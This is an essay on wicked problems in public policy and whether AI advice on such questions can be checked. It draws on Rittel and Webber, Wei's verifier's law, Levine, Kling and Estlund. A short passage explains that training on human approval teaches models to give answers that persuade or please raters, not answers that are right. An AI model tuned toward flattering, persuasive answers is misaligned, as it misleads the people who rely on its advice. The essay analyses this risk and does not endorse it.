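# Wicked problems and trust in AI advice on public questions

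## Wicked problems, tame problems and checkable answers

In the study of planning and public policy, a wicked problem is one that nobody can state definitively, that has no natural stopping point, and whose solutions nobody can test conclusively. Deciding where to build a freeway is one of the original examples. A tame problem, such as solving an equation, has a clear statement and an agreed way to tell whether someone has solved it. Horst Rittel, a design theorist, and Melvin Webber, a planner, both professors at the University of California, Berkeley, published the distinction in 1973 and claimed that nearly all public policy questions are wicked. They used "wicked" to mean something like "malignant" or "tricky", not morally wrong.

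The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because it affects whether people can check an AI system's answers. Anyone with the right training can check its solution to an equation, or run a program it has written, without trusting the system. If Rittel and Webber are right, nobody can check its advice about the freeway in the same way.

### Where the idea came from

Rittel had studied mathematics and theoretical physics and had worked in operations research, which uses mathematical models to improve the running of factories, transport and similar systems. By the late 1960s he no longer believed such methods could settle social questions, and he explained why in seminars at Berkeley. The earliest printed account is *Wicked Problems* (Churchman, 1967), a two-page guest editorial in *Management Science* by a colleague who heard him. It credits Rittel with the term, which he used for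 social problems that are badly formulated, with confusing information, many clients and decision makers who hold conflicting values, and confusing effects throughout the whole system. Churchman added that proposed solutions often turn out worse than the symptoms. Rittel had not said how many problems were like this, but Churchman had the impression that the only exceptions came from the world of play, in which he included nursery school and academia.

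Churchman worried about honesty. He wrote that analysts in operations research solve one piece of a wicked problem and leave the rest to a manager, and that they may tell the manager so candidly. He doubted that this was enough, because a model or a "large computer program" backed by months of expensive data collection gives the impression that most of the problem has gone away, whatever the analyst says about its limits. He asked, but did not answer, whether informing the manager means clearing oneself legally or trying to reach a real mutual understanding of what remains unsolved.

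Rittel and Webber presented the idea to a panel of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Boston in December 1969. Their working paper *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1972), a revision of the Boston text, began with the puzzle that Americans were turning against their professionals just when the professionals seemed to be getting good at their work. The public objected to school programmes, urban renewal projects, the style of policing, welfare offices and highway routes, and did so in the courts, in the streets and in election campaigns.

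Rittel and Webber's explanation was that the professions' work had changed. Earlier generations of engineers and officials had paved the streets, piped in clean water, laid the sewers and nearly ended the worst diseases. Most people agreed on those goals, so professionals could be judged on how efficiently they met them. Once the easier problems were solved, the professions turned to more stubborn ones, and a public with many different values began to ask who gained and who lost. Attempts in the 1960s to define the nation's goals, through a presidential commission, new budgeting systems and social indicators, had mostly failed to produce anything usable. Rittel and Webber concluded that the social professions had copied the methods of science and engineering and applied them to a different kind of problem. They offered this diagnosis without data on why people protested, and the revolts they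 mention over race and the war in Vietnam surely had other causes too. However, their account of the problems does not depend on this diagnosis.

*Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, published in *Policy Sciences* in 1973, made the idea famous in nearly the same wording. Its abstract opens with the claim that the search for a scientific basis for social policy "is bound to fail".

### The ten properties

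Rittel and Webber's examples of tame problems are solving an equation, analysing an unknown chemical compound and forcing checkmate in five moves. In each, the goal is clear, and so is whether someone has reached it. Their examples of wicked problems are siting a freeway, adjusting a tax rate, reforming a school curriculum and fighting crime. *The Corona crisis*, a later application of the concept to the pandemic, states explicitly that tame problems can be hard. Most players may fail to find a mate in five, but once someone has found it, any competent player can go through the moves and confirm it.

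The ten properties of a wicked problem, in their order and in plain words, are these:

1. It has no definitive formulation. One can write down everything a person needs in order to solve an equation. What a person needs to know about a wicked problem depends on the solution that he or she has in mind.
2. It has no stopping rule. The chess player knows when the job is over. The planner stops because time, money or patience has run out.
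3. Its solutions are good or bad, and never true or false. Chemists can check a proposed formula against established criteria and will normally agree. Many parties are entitled to judge a plan, and none of them has the power to fix the rules for judging it.
4. It allows no immediate and no ultimate test. The consequences of a plan spread for years through lives that nobody can trace in full, and the late ones may outweigh everything gained at the start.
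5. Every attempt at it is a "one-shot operation". A lost chess game rarely matters to anyone else. A city cannot build a freeway to see how it works and then easily correct it, and pupils carry the effects of an experimental curriculum into adult life.
6. Nobody can list all its possible solutions or all the permitted moves. Chess has a finite set of rules. Proposals against street crime run from disarming the police to repealing the laws that define the offences, and no rulebook excludes any of them in advance.
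7. It is essentially unique. A city that plans a subway may look much like San Francisco, and a difference in commuters' habits may still matter more than all the likenesses.
8. One can regard it as a symptom of another problem. Street crime may point to a lack of opportunity, or to permissiveness, or to wealth, and logic does not fix the level at which to attack it.
9. People can explain it in many ways, and the explanation they choose settles the kind of remedy. They tend to choose the one that suits their intentions and the means they have at hand.
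10. The planner "has no right to be wrong". Scientists do not blame a colleague whose hypothesis fails. Planners answer for what their plans do to people.

Most of the argument rests on the first property, which Rittel and Webber illustrate with poverty. Poverty partly means low income, which may result from a weak national or regional economy or from workers' lack of skills. Someone who blames a lack of skills places the problem in the schools and so proposes to change them, while someone who blames ill health proposes to change the health services. The same thing happens as the causes become more specific. If mental health care lacks community centres, the remedy is to provide them; if the centres treat people badly, the remedy is to train the staff. Rittel and Webber conclude that a planner who has finished stating the problem has already stated a solution.

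Rittel and Webber draw a slightly stronger conclusion than their example supports. Blaming poverty on a lack of skills gives policy a direction but leaves open dozens of quite different school reforms. Still, people often disagree about the direction itself, so even the weaker claim counts against the textbook procedure of understanding the problem, then gathering information and then solving it. It also counts against the belief that an optimisation model (a calculation of the best choice under stated limits) can settle the matter. Someone must first decide which options the model considers, which constraints it respects and what counts as success. That, they write, "is the wicked part of the problem". Similarly, an official who asks an AI system "How can the city raise the skills of its poorest workers?" has already treated poverty as a problem of skills, and even an excellent answer will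 leave that assumption in place. Rittel and Webber wanted planners to work out the problem and the solution together, in argument with the people concerned.

The heading of the third property uses "good-or-bad", but the text below it lists "better or worse" among the things people are more likely to say, along with "satisfying" and "good enough". A judge needs some threshold to call a plan good, but can rank two plans without one. Ranking therefore requires less, although the parties may still rank the same two plans in opposite orders.

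### What it takes to check an answer

Rittel and Webber give a fair description of checking in their remarks on equations and compounds. There are established criteria, qualified people who know them can apply them independently, and the verdict is normally unambiguous. A checkable answer, then, is one that qualified people can test against an agreed standard, meaning a criterion that the people entitled to judge the answer accept before they see it. Otherwise each judge could pick the criterion that favours the answer he already likes. Checkable answers are convenient because it doesn't matter who or what produced them, so a correct proof is as good from a stranger or a machine as from a famous mathematician.

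A standard is of little use unless someone can complete the test, and the time needed to do so varies enormously. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. His example at the other extreme is a novel diet. Anybody can propose in a few seconds that people should eat only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet benefits a general population.

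Checking an answer that recommends an action usually also requires repeating the action. The outcome depends partly on luck and on whatever else was happening at the time, so to isolate the action's effect, people need to try it more than once under similar conditions and see what happens without it. The solution to an equation doesn't need repeated trials, because testing it changes nothing and the next person can test it again.

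Rittel and Webber did not sort their ten properties of wicked problems. This section sorts them by what each one takes away from a person who wants to check an answer.

Wicked problems lack an agreed standard for judging answers because of their first, second, third and ninth properties: no definitive formulation, no stopping rule, no true-or-false solutions, and a free choice of explanation. Someone who traces poverty to bad schools and someone who traces it to a weak regional economy will read the same plan as an answer to different questions. Even if they agree on the question, without a stopping rule they have no shared test for when a plan is finished, and neither can impose one on the other. They can also reopen the dispute afterward because they are free to choose how to explain the results, just as two people can look at the same crime figures and disagree about whether a larger police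 force worked.

The fourth, sixth and eighth properties rule out *a complete test*, even among people who share a standard. Suppose everyone affected by the freeway agreed to judge it by the total time it saves travellers over its life. Evidence would keep arriving for decades (no ultimate test). Showing that the chosen route is the best would require comparing it with every alternative, and nobody has a full list of those (no enumerable solutions). A plan can also succeed at its own level while doing harm at the level above (every problem a symptom of another). Rittel and Webber's example is an office that computerises its paperwork. Costs fall and the work runs more smoothly, so the plan passes its test. But it also entrenches the existing organisation, which becomes more expensive to restructure later, and the people who now control the information may use their new power to resist changes.

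Wicked problems do not allow *repetition*, because of their fifth and seventh properties. Engineers often face incomplete tests too, but they can build another prototype. Planners cannot do the same when a one-shot attempt changes the situation for good, because a second freeway would go up in a city that the first had already altered. If every problem is also essentially unique, planners cannot safely rely on results from other cities either. Rittel and Webber put this last point cautiously, writing that there "always might be" a further difference of overriding importance. A planner cannot rule out such a difference, but experience elsewhere could still count as evidence.

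The tenth property is different because it concerns responsibility. It changes the consequences of an error without making the error harder to detect. A structural engineer, for example, is liable for calculations that anyone can check.

Some readers have wanted to condense the ten properties to four or five. Nautilus Institute's *Ten Criteria for Wicked Problems* calls that a mistake because each property records a particular frustration that Rittel and Webber had met in social planning. The objection is reasonable, and the sorting above is rough at the edges. A free choice of explanation, for example, damages both the test and the standard, since a defender can always find a reason why the expected effect did not appear. The sorting is meant only to show which part of checking fails, because a remedy for one part may not help another. Waiting thirty years, for instance, will complete some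 tests but will not by itself produce an agreed standard.

### Answers nobody can confirm and answers that do not exist

A policy question may have a true answer that nobody can confirm, or it may have no single true answer. People often fail to distinguish these two cases when they discuss wicked problems.

In the freeway example, the city can choose an eastern or a western route. There is presumably a fact about which would carry more traffic in its thirtieth year, but the city will build only one, so nobody will ever observe the comparison. Two people who knew every consequence of both routes could still disagree about whether it is right to demolish a neighbourhood to save suburban commuters ten minutes a day, because they might weigh the same facts differently.

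*Crossing the wicked frontier*, a survey of environmental research, reports a similar distinction from a scholar named Miller. He uses "trans-science" for questions that science could in principle answer but for a lack of time and money. He treats value-laden problems separately, because their solution depends on what the people involved choose and value. He keeps the word "wicked" for problems that people cannot easily bound and have no ready conceptual or technical tools to address. The survey reports that other writers count both the practical obstacles and the differences of value as part of what makes an environmental problem wicked.

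Rittel and Webber belong with the second camp, which makes their argument somewhat less precise. Plans have far-reaching consequences and cannot be rerun, which is reason to think that nobody can find out which of two plans is better, but not that neither is better. For the stronger conclusion, which their abstract states as the absence of "definitive and objective answers", they need the argument from plural values: different groups judge by different scales, and no theory determines which scale society should use. That argument may well succeed, and they took it to count against expert judgement as much as against public opinion, but the difficulty of forecasting does not support it.

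When a question has an answer but the answer is unknown, one adviser can still be more reliable than another, and a good record on similar questions that were later answered is some evidence of that. Better data and better models also help. If a question has no single true answer, advice on it can't be judged by whether it gives the true answer. One can still ask whether the adviser has the facts right, whether the plan is worse for everybody than some alternative, and whose values the advice reflects. Most policy questions contain some of each kind, and a reader who is told only to build the eastern route can't tell how much of that advice is forecast and how much is value judgment.

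### Training on automatic checks and training on approval

A language model, the type of AI system behind today's chatbots, first learns to predict what comes next in a huge body of text. Developers then train it further, largely by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, people or automatic checks score them, and the training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

gu-log's *Sebastian Raschka's 2025 LLM Review* (2026), a popular summary of a review of that year's models, describes the method that relies on people. The model writes a number of responses and hired annotators mark them as good or bad. This is slow and expensive, and the marks are inconsistent: ask ten people whether a response is good, the summary jokes, and you might get seven different answers. What the model learns from such marks is to produce responses that people approve of when they read them.

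A verifiable reward is a score that a computer assigns by an automatic check. Developers pick tasks with a clear right answer, mostly in mathematics and programming. If the final number is correct or the program passes its tests, the model gets the reward; otherwise it gets nothing. In his review of 2025, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) dates the breakthrough in training with these rewards to September 2024, when OpenAI released its models o1 and o1-mini. He quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who by December 2025 was describing this training as the new major stage in building a model. Karpathy wrote that models trained this way on mathematical and coding puzzles develop strategies that look like reasoning to people, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations and going back and forth until something works.

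Karpathy also described the conditions under which an AI system can practise a task, in a passage that Willison reproduced in November 2025. The environment must be resettable, so that the system can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make a great many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that an automated process can score each one. The freeway meets none of these conditions. The city cannot be reset after construction, a single attempt takes decades, and no automated process can give a score on which the parties would agree.

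Wei gives a longer list of five conditions, the first of which is that "everyone agrees what good solutions are". The others are that checking takes seconds, that many answers can be checked at once, that the result closely tracks real quality, and that the check can rank answers by how good they are. From these he derives what he calls verifier's law, which is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. "Proportional" is too strong, since he measures nothing. His main evidence is that AI has so far solved most of the benchmarks (standard test sets) that people have proposed, and that most of these are easy to verify. As he grants, a benchmark that was hard to verify would struggle to become popular, so there are few such benchmarks that AI could have failed. The mechanism is still plausible, because a system learns more from many clear signals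 than from a few unclear ones.

Wei notes that people can often make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand, such as preparing an answer key or good test cases. For a policy question, though, much of this work would be getting the parties to accept a criterion, which is the step Rittel and Webber called the wicked part.

A verifiable reward also requires a program that can check the answer in moments. Mathematicians can check a proof written in ordinary prose, but it may take them weeks. Qualified people can check some answers that computers cannot. These include much of the factual content of policy advice, such as whether the cited figures are real, whether the law permits the measure and whether the sums add up.

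For the rest of the advice, developers have no check to train on. They can reward what people approve of, or hope that skill learned on mathematics and code carries over. Approval is a weak signal here because even a careful annotator reads a recommendation on the freeway years before any of its consequences arrive, and judges it by just one of the many sets of values held by the people affected. A high rating shows that the answer persuaded or pleased that annotator. A user who asks the same system for an integral and for a view on the tax rate gets both in the same fluent, orderly prose, with no sign that an automatic check may have shaped the first answer but could not have settled the second.

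## The view that public questions have no correct answer for an AI to find

If a public question has no correct answer, an AI system cannot find one, however much it improves. Better data and longer reasoning would make its forecasts more accurate but would not settle which option to choose. Rittel and Webber argued something close to this about human experts, and their argument does not depend on the expert being human.

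### Why experts cannot settle the question

At the end of their article, Rittel and Webber ask how a society can set goals when its members want different things. To answer, an expert would need a theory that identifies the best state of society, and Rittel and Webber think nobody has one. Economists had looked for a social-welfare function, a formula that combines how well each person is doing into a single measure for the whole society. Rittel and Webber doubt that any such measure could be objective and non-partisan. The common substitute is to let individuals choose and treat the sum of their choices as the public good, but they point out that air pollution also results from individual choices.

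"Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" argues that handing the decision to professionals begs the question. An engineer knows how to build a freeway along either of two routes, but the proposal assumes that the engineer's training also covers whether a commuter's time should count for more than a resident's home. An engineer who decides that is acting on personal values, as everyone else in the dispute is, which is why the paper says that "the expert is also the player in a political game".

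A city that replaced a biased expert with a fair-minded one would face the same difficulty, because in Rittel and Webber's view there is "no objective definition of equity" to apply. Vermaas observes in *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber's Dilemmas* that later writers on public administration took up wicked problems but hardly discussed this part of Rittel and Webber's article. Vermaas traces the dilemmas to the way present institutions work and concludes that better administrative methods cannot remove them. An AI system that only improved those methods would presumably not remove them either.

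### The planning system that corrects itself

Early in their article, Rittel and Webber described the opposite ideal, a "cybernetic" process of government that steers itself by feedback. The system would continuously search for goals, identify problems, forecast changes outside its control, invent strategies and work out their consequences. It would simultaneously monitor statistics on the public and feed the results back to correct its errors. They called such a system unattainable and added that it might not even be desirable.

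Peter Levine, a professor of citizenship and public affairs at Tufts University, quotes this passage in *Will AI Solve Our Wicked Problems?* (2026). He notes that the system would have taken enormous labour in 1973 and that many people now imagine AI works this way or soon will.

The United Arab Emirates has proposed something similar. In January 2026 it presented a white paper at Davos on a "digital twin" of its regulations, a live computer model of the country's rules. According to Shafaqna's *UAE Explores AI-Assisted, Dynamic Lawmaking*, the model would bring together all legislation and case law, find gaps, help to draft new laws and track their effects. However, Nandkeolyar reports in *UAE introduces inaugural whitepaper on regulatory intelligence at Davos* that AI would be an assistant and human judgement would remain the final authority. The plan therefore includes the monitoring and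 feedback that Rittel and Webber describe, but people would make the final decisions about goals.

"Unattainable" and "undesirable" are separate objections. A lack of knowledge would support the first, and AI might reduce that lack. The second would apply even if the system worked.

### What a planner cannot know

The economist Arnold Kling makes the first criticism in *Not Even Artificial Intelligence Can Make Central Planning Work*, which Reason magazine printed in June 2024 under the headline *Wicked Problems Remain*. He is arguing against people who reason that chatbots have absorbed enormous amounts of data, that data produce knowledge, and that knowledge will enable computers to plan an economy.

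Kling objects that chatbots find patterns in text without understanding what it means. When he asked ChatGPT to summarise his views on the 2008 financial crisis, the summary included explanations that other economists favour and he does not. This is the weaker half of his case, since it depends on how good chatbots were at the time. A later system could summarise his papers perfectly without refuting the other half.

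That other half comes from Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that much of the knowledge an economy needs is tacit or dispersed. People cannot put tacit knowledge into words, so they cannot enter it into a computer. Dispersed knowledge is scattered in fragments among many people. Prices make use of both. A family may not know how it would trade a larger kitchen against a shorter commute until it compares two houses and their prices. Kling adds that nobody can tell in advance how people will use a new product, citing Apple's Vision Pro headset. A firm that guesses wrong makes a loss and has to adapt, whereas planners who had abolished prices would not even learn of their mistakes.

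He does allow that AI could help economists with simulations. They could create thousands of synthetic characters, let them interact under different policies and compare the results. He expects this to improve modestly on existing models, but not to justify handing the economy to a central computer.

Others disagree about whether Hayek's argument still holds. Acemoglu (2023), in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, suggests that AI may have changed the terms of the debate even if Hayek was right about decentralisation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is closer to Kling. He argues in a working paper that planners with AI still could not collect enough data to predict accurately, according to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025).

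Nearly all of this argument concerns answers that exist but that a planner cannot reach. One part goes further. If people form some of their preferences only when they face a choice, those preferences do not exist beforehand for an AI system to discover. But Kling's remedy, the market, is little help to a city deciding where to build a freeway. Nobody sells rival routes through the same neighbourhood, so the city has no market prices to use in choosing between them.

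### Two routes and a perfect forecast

Suppose an AI system can predict every effect of a freeway. It predicts that route A will save the average commuter 10 minutes a day and displace 200 households, while route B will save 6 minutes and displace 50. Everyone accepts these figures, and nobody cares about any other effect.

Route A saves 4 minutes more than route B and displaces 150 more households, or 37.5 households for each extra minute. Let *r* be the number of displaced households that a person would accept for one minute saved. Route A then scores 10*r* − 200, route B scores 6*r* − 50, and building nothing scores zero. The person should prefer route A to route B if *r* is above 37.5, and route B to route A if it is below.

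| Households accepted per minute saved (*r*) | Score of route A | Score of route B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −150 | −20 | Build neither |
| 30 | 100 | 130 | Route B |
| 45 | 250 | 220 | Route A |

The same forecast therefore supports three different decisions, depending on *r*. Because *r* expresses how much one group's loss should count against another's gain, and is not an effect of either freeway, the forecast doesn't contain it. A more accurate forecast would change the 10, the 200, the 6 or the 50, and so might move the turning point, but people would still need a value of *r* to compare with it.

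Even if an AI system knew what rate each person holds, by asking them or by inferring it from what they pay for shorter journeys and what they would accept to move house, it would still need a rule for combining the rates. Suppose it correctly finds that the five people in a town hold rates of 10, 20, 30, 60 and 130. The average is 50, which favours route A. The middle value is 30, which favours route B, as would a majority vote, by three to two. Using the average gives great weight to the one resident who cares intensely about commuting, while a vote doesn't measure how much anybody cares. Inferring the rates from spending would add another choice, since people with more money can pay more for the same minute.

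Rittel and Webber saw this gap in the search for a social-welfare function. They wrote in their abstract that it makes no sense to talk of "optimal solutions" to social problems "unless severe qualifications are imposed first". In the table, fixing *r* at 30 is such a qualification. A computer can then prove that route B is optimal, but the dispute is now about whether *r* should be 30.

### Levine's answer: AI could do it, and people might let it

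Levine was teaching Rittel and Webber's article while reading predictions that AI would wipe out large numbers of jobs. He wondered whether specialising in wicked problems might be the way to find interesting work in future. That would be good advice only if AI could not solve them, so he asked what makes them wicked.

Levine finds three sources of difficulty. The first is knowledge. A school system, for example, has a vast and unique set of characteristics and is causally tied to the rest of society, so it is hard to study by conventional scientific methods. Levine does not rule out that a large enough language model could overcome this by modelling a wide part of society. The second is moral choice, since people debating a policy want to know what should happen as well as what would happen. The third is responsibility and legitimacy, or who has the standing to decide.

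Levine also put the question to two chatbots. ChatGPT replied that "AI can optimize for values, but it cannot choose them in a legitimate way". Claude's reply put more weight on the inability of the people affected to agree on what the problem is. Levine reads both as implying that AI models lack the right to resolve such problems. These replies are poor evidence about what AI can do, because developers can train a model to give them. Levine later makes much the same point.

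He then sets out three accounts of how people decide questions of value:

- People happen to want some things and hate others, and policies matter because of how they feel. An AI system feels nothing, so its wants don't count, and people should decide together. Levine objects that people may want very bad things. He also asks whether, if wants are all there is, anything could be better than satisfying as many as possible, which a computer could work out.
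- Questions of value have right and wrong answers. One candidate is the utilitarian rule of maximising total welfare, perhaps with constraints. A computer could then calculate what is best, possibly with less bias than a person. Levine replies that nobody has settled which rule is correct, and he doubts that good moral reasoning follows a rule of this kind. In his view people judge a whole thing, such as a school, and do not add up separate variables.
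- All moral opinions are subjective, including the opinion that people's preferences deserve satisfying. In that case it does not matter what anyone does, and society might as well use a computer or roll a die. Levine's answer is that it plainly does matter.

None of these accounts rules out using AI. On the first, a computer could maximise satisfied preferences, though the case of the five residents shows that someone must still define what maximising means. On the second, it could apply the correct rule if anyone knew it. The third gives no reason to exclude it. His doubt about rules in moral reasoning comes closest, but it isn't a firm barrier, because a language model does not need an explicit moral formula to produce a judgement about a whole school.

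Levine tentatively suggests that AI resembles a social institution more than a human brain. Medicine turns vast amounts of information and many people's decisions into advice, and a labour market turns preferences into wages. Another of his examples is the integrated assessment model, a computer model that estimates the global effects of carbon emissions and the costs and benefits of proposed remedies. Researchers have built up these models over half a century from thousands of findings. No one person understands more than a tiny part of what goes into them, yet they are human products. A language model likewise processes human text by rules to produce more text, using software and data centres that people built.

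Institutions like these deal with complexity, uncertainty and conflicts of value all the time. Levine concludes that AI can do so too, and that people "will be able to ask it for answers to wicked problems". If today's chatbots decline to answer, it is because their makers have so far chosen to have them do so. He fears that people will accept AI's answers because their own are not definitively better and because AI responds instantly at low cost. They would then lose many jobs that involve making decisions, and would no longer be the ones who decide, a role he thinks is valuable in itself.

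He admits he is biased in thinking that AI's rules are worse than those of law, democracy or science, but he does not say what is wrong with them. This is a gap in the essay, because his comparison rests on the rules. A court and a language model can both produce an answer to a dispute over land, but people have reasons to obey the court that are unrelated to how well its judgment is written.

### Whether disagreement shows that there is no truth

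Rittel and Webber argue that because people hold different values, policies "cannot be meaningfully correct or false", but this does not follow without a further premise.

In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* (2008), the philosopher David Enoch examines the argument that there is no objective truth about slavery because the ancient Greeks believed it was permissible and people today believe it is not. He replies that these premises show at most that no truth about slavery is universally accepted. The Greeks who approved of it may have been wrong. The argument would work if it also assumed that neither side was mistaken, but hardly anyone would grant this unless they already rejected objective moral truth.

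A more careful version of this view treats disagreement as evidence. It holds that moral opinions may vary so much because they reflect ways of life rather than facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives the usual replies. Many moral disputes rest on factual ones, as when people disagree about the death penalty because they disagree about its effects. Self-interest distorts other disputes. Both replies apply to the freeway dispute. Commuters and residents often disagree about how much traffic there will be, and each group stands to gain if its view prevails, so their disagreement is weak evidence that no fair rate exists.

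People who deny that there are moral truths answer that some disagreements would survive full information and clear thinking. The encyclopedia calls these disagreements "radical" and describes possible examples. In 1954 the philosopher Richard Brandt described differences in basic moral attitudes between the Hopi people and white Americans that he could not trace to different factual beliefs. Later writers have pointed to the "culture of honour" in the American South, which permits harsh responses to minor insults. They present this case as tentative, and the encyclopedia suggests it may be too early to estimate confidently how much moral disagreement is radical. Rittel and Webber's stronger claim is therefore unproven, although nobody has refuted it.

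Even without a settled truth about values, one plan can be worse than another by everyone's standards. A route C that saved 6 minutes and displaced 80 households would save no more time than route B and displace 30 more households. Anyone who counts displacement as a loss would prefer route B, whatever rate they use to weigh time against displacement, so an AI system that recommended route C would be giving all of them bad advice.

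False facts can also make the advice wrong. Suppose the system recommends route B, and a clerk then discovers that it would displace 250 households, not 50. Route B is now slower than route A and would displace more households, so residents can see that the recommendation is wrong without agreeing on a rate for trading time against homes. Rittel and Webber's own phrase "better or worse" allows for both kinds of error.

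### Whether the truth would give anyone the right to decide

Suppose there is a true rate after all, say 30 households per minute, and an AI system has found it. Defenders of the view can accept that the rate is true but deny that anyone, human or machine, has the authority to declare it the standard for everybody else. The view would then lose little of its practical force.

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others what should be done. He denies that this knowledge gives them authority, by which he means the moral power to require others to act. He calls it the expert/boss fallacy to infer a right to rule from knowledge, and answers it with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than the patient, but the doctor's right to operate comes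 mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so political authority needs some other basis.

Elsewhere Estlund describes why people are tempted to deny that there is political truth. If some people know what society ought to do, that looks like a strong reason to give them power. Many find rule by experts morally absurd, so they deny that there is anything to know. On his account, they can reject rule by experts without denying political truth, and the same could be said to Rittel and Webber. Their objection to the expert as political player would still hold if one freeway were found to be objectively best.

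Estlund proposes a test of acceptability in place of expertise. A justification for power must be acceptable to a wide range of reasonable points of view, including mistaken ones, though not to the crazy or the vicious. For example, even if one religion and its political implications are true, people who reasonably doubt it can still object if its believers rule them on that basis. In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, published as Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund observed that the argument for such rule is no better with economists in the place of Catholics. It doesn't seem to be any better with an AI system either. Residents who reasonably doubt that the system has found the true rate would lose their homes because of a claim that nobody can show them is correct.

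Caplan disagreed in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), answering that "because I know best", when true, is a more satisfactory reason than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that the test comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. The suspicion has some force, because the test depends on who counts as reasonable, and Estlund concedes that defining that group needs more work. Estlund holds that democratic decisions bind people partly because the procedure tends to do better than chance, and in a way that reasonable people can recognise. He does not rest democracy on numbers or on fairness alone, noting that a coin toss is perfectly fair but nobody would accept it as a substitute for an election.

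This argument limits how much authority an AI system could gain from being right, and it applies to power more than to advice. A council may listen to a system that recommends route B, as a patient may listen to a doctor, without giving it any authority. But the council cannot tell the displaced households that the matter is closed because the system knows best.

Estlund's model for a binding decision is the jury trial. A verdict has moral force, within limits, even when it is mistaken, because the court has heard evidence, allowed cross-examination and had a group of people deliberate. Levine's fear looks more serious in light of this model. If a town adopted an AI system's rate because it arrived in seconds and cost almost nothing, its decision would have none of the procedure that gives a mistaken verdict moral force.

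## The view that the concept of a wicked problem is mistaken

Rittel and Webber argued that planners cannot prove their answers right because policy problems differ in kind from the problems of science and engineering. Several philosophers and policy scholars reject this distinction, and some would also drop the term "wicked problem". These critics deny that Rittel and Webber's ten properties separate problems such as poverty and climate change from the ones scientists work on, though they don't think such problems are easy.

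### How tame science is

In *De lömska lömska problemen* ("The wicked, wicked problems"), the philosophers Arrhenius and Roussos (2025) accuse Rittel and Webber of comparing policy with an oversimplified model of engineering and mistaking that model for science. In the model, a problem is well defined from the start, and an algorithm works through a list of possible solutions until a stopping rule ends the search. Arrhenius and Roussos allow that this may have suited the American planning debate of the 1960s, but point out that natural scientists also face problems that are hard to define and that lack both clear criteria for a solution and a clear way to test one.

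Their example is equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is roughly how much the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. How researchers model it affects later results that matter morally and politically, so disagreements that look technical take on some of the complexity that people associate with wicked problems. The example supports part of the charge. Nobody can run the experiment of doubling a planet's carbon dioxide, so the question has no quick test and allows no repetition. But there is presumably a fact about how far the planet would warm, and it does not depend on whose interests count. The question is therefore more like asking how much traffic the freeway will carry in its thirtieth year than asking whether that traffic is worth the loss of a neighbourhood.

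Arrhenius and Roussos also think that Rittel and Webber ignored social science. The claim that a scientific basis for social policy "is bound to fail" was hardly true when they wrote it, and researchers have since spent decades measuring the causes of social problems and the effects of policies, for instance with field experiments on poverty. If people call a problem wicked partly because they underrate this work, fewer problems may be wicked than they suppose. But Arrhenius and Roussos accept that many social problems involve disagreements about values. Better social science weakens the case that social problems have the properties concerning testing and repetition, but it does little about the lack of an agreed standard.

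Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, gave a different account of tameness in 1973, the year of Rittel and Webber's article. As Hoppe and Turnbull summarise it in *The politicality of problem structuring*, a well-structured problem is reliably paired with a solution, so solving it is like doing a mathematics exercise. Simon claimed that most problems are ill-structured, and that the well-structured ones are ill-structured problems that professionals have already processed. Over a long time, they broke each problem into parts and added constraints one by one until only an exercise remained. Engineering students can calculate the load on a simple bridge as homework today because generations of engineers worked on the problem in this way.

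On this account, problems become tame through work, so today's wicked problem could become an exercise for a later generation. That somewhat weakens the "bound to fail" claim. However, the engineers who tamed the problem of building a bridge all wanted it to stay up, whereas commuters and residents want different things from a freeway and may never accept the same constraints. Hoppe and Turnbull explain "ill-structured" as "wicked" here, but a problem can lack structure without causing disagreement.

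Farrell and Hooker argued in 2013 that science and design share the features that supposedly mark wicked problems. The question of why animals age fits this description. A biologist who studies it cannot say exactly what needs explaining before she has some theory of ageing. She will never finish the subject, and she can usually explain a surprising result in several ways. Her work differs from planning a freeway partly because she can repeat an experiment on mice, whereas a planner cannot try out a freeway without demolishing people's homes.

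### Properties that fit everything or almost nothing

Arrhenius and Roussos's second charge is that the ten properties are too vague to define anything. Every social problem is wicked on a wide reading of them, and almost none is on a narrow reading. Their objections suggest the following pairs of readings, though Arrhenius and Roussos do not set the two side by side for each property.

| Property | Wide reading | Narrow reading |
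|---|---|---|
| No stopping rule | Nothing in the problem itself tells people when to stop | People could never have good reason to regard the work as finished |
| No ultimate test | Some consequences may always arrive later | Nobody can learn anything reliable about whether a plan worked |
| One-shot attempt | Every action leaves traces | Nobody can correct the action or learn from it |
| Essentially unique | Every case differs from every other in some way | The differences are so great that no lesson carries over |

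The wide readings are true of nearly everything people do. Few problems have stopping rules like those of games and algorithms, and people run out of time and money on trivial jobs too. Many decisions outside planning also lack an ultimate test. Philosophers call this the problem of cluelessness. If the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, nobody can tell whether an act is right, because even a small one may change the distant future in ways that nobody can trace. Critics of that theory of ethics say this about every action. Arrhenius and Roussos find no reason in Rittel and Webber's article why it should be true of only one category of problem.

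The narrow readings are hard to believe. Engineers can correct a badly built motorway. Every patient is unique, yet medicine works because patients are alike enough, and Arrhenius and Roussos think the same is true of motorways. They agree that San Francisco could not build its subway from Stockholm's blueprints, but its planners could still learn from Stockholm's system. They accept that governments and international bodies have sometimes copied policies carelessly from one place to another. Their example is the International Monetary Fund's structural adjustment programmes, though they add that ideology may explain that case better than incompetence does.

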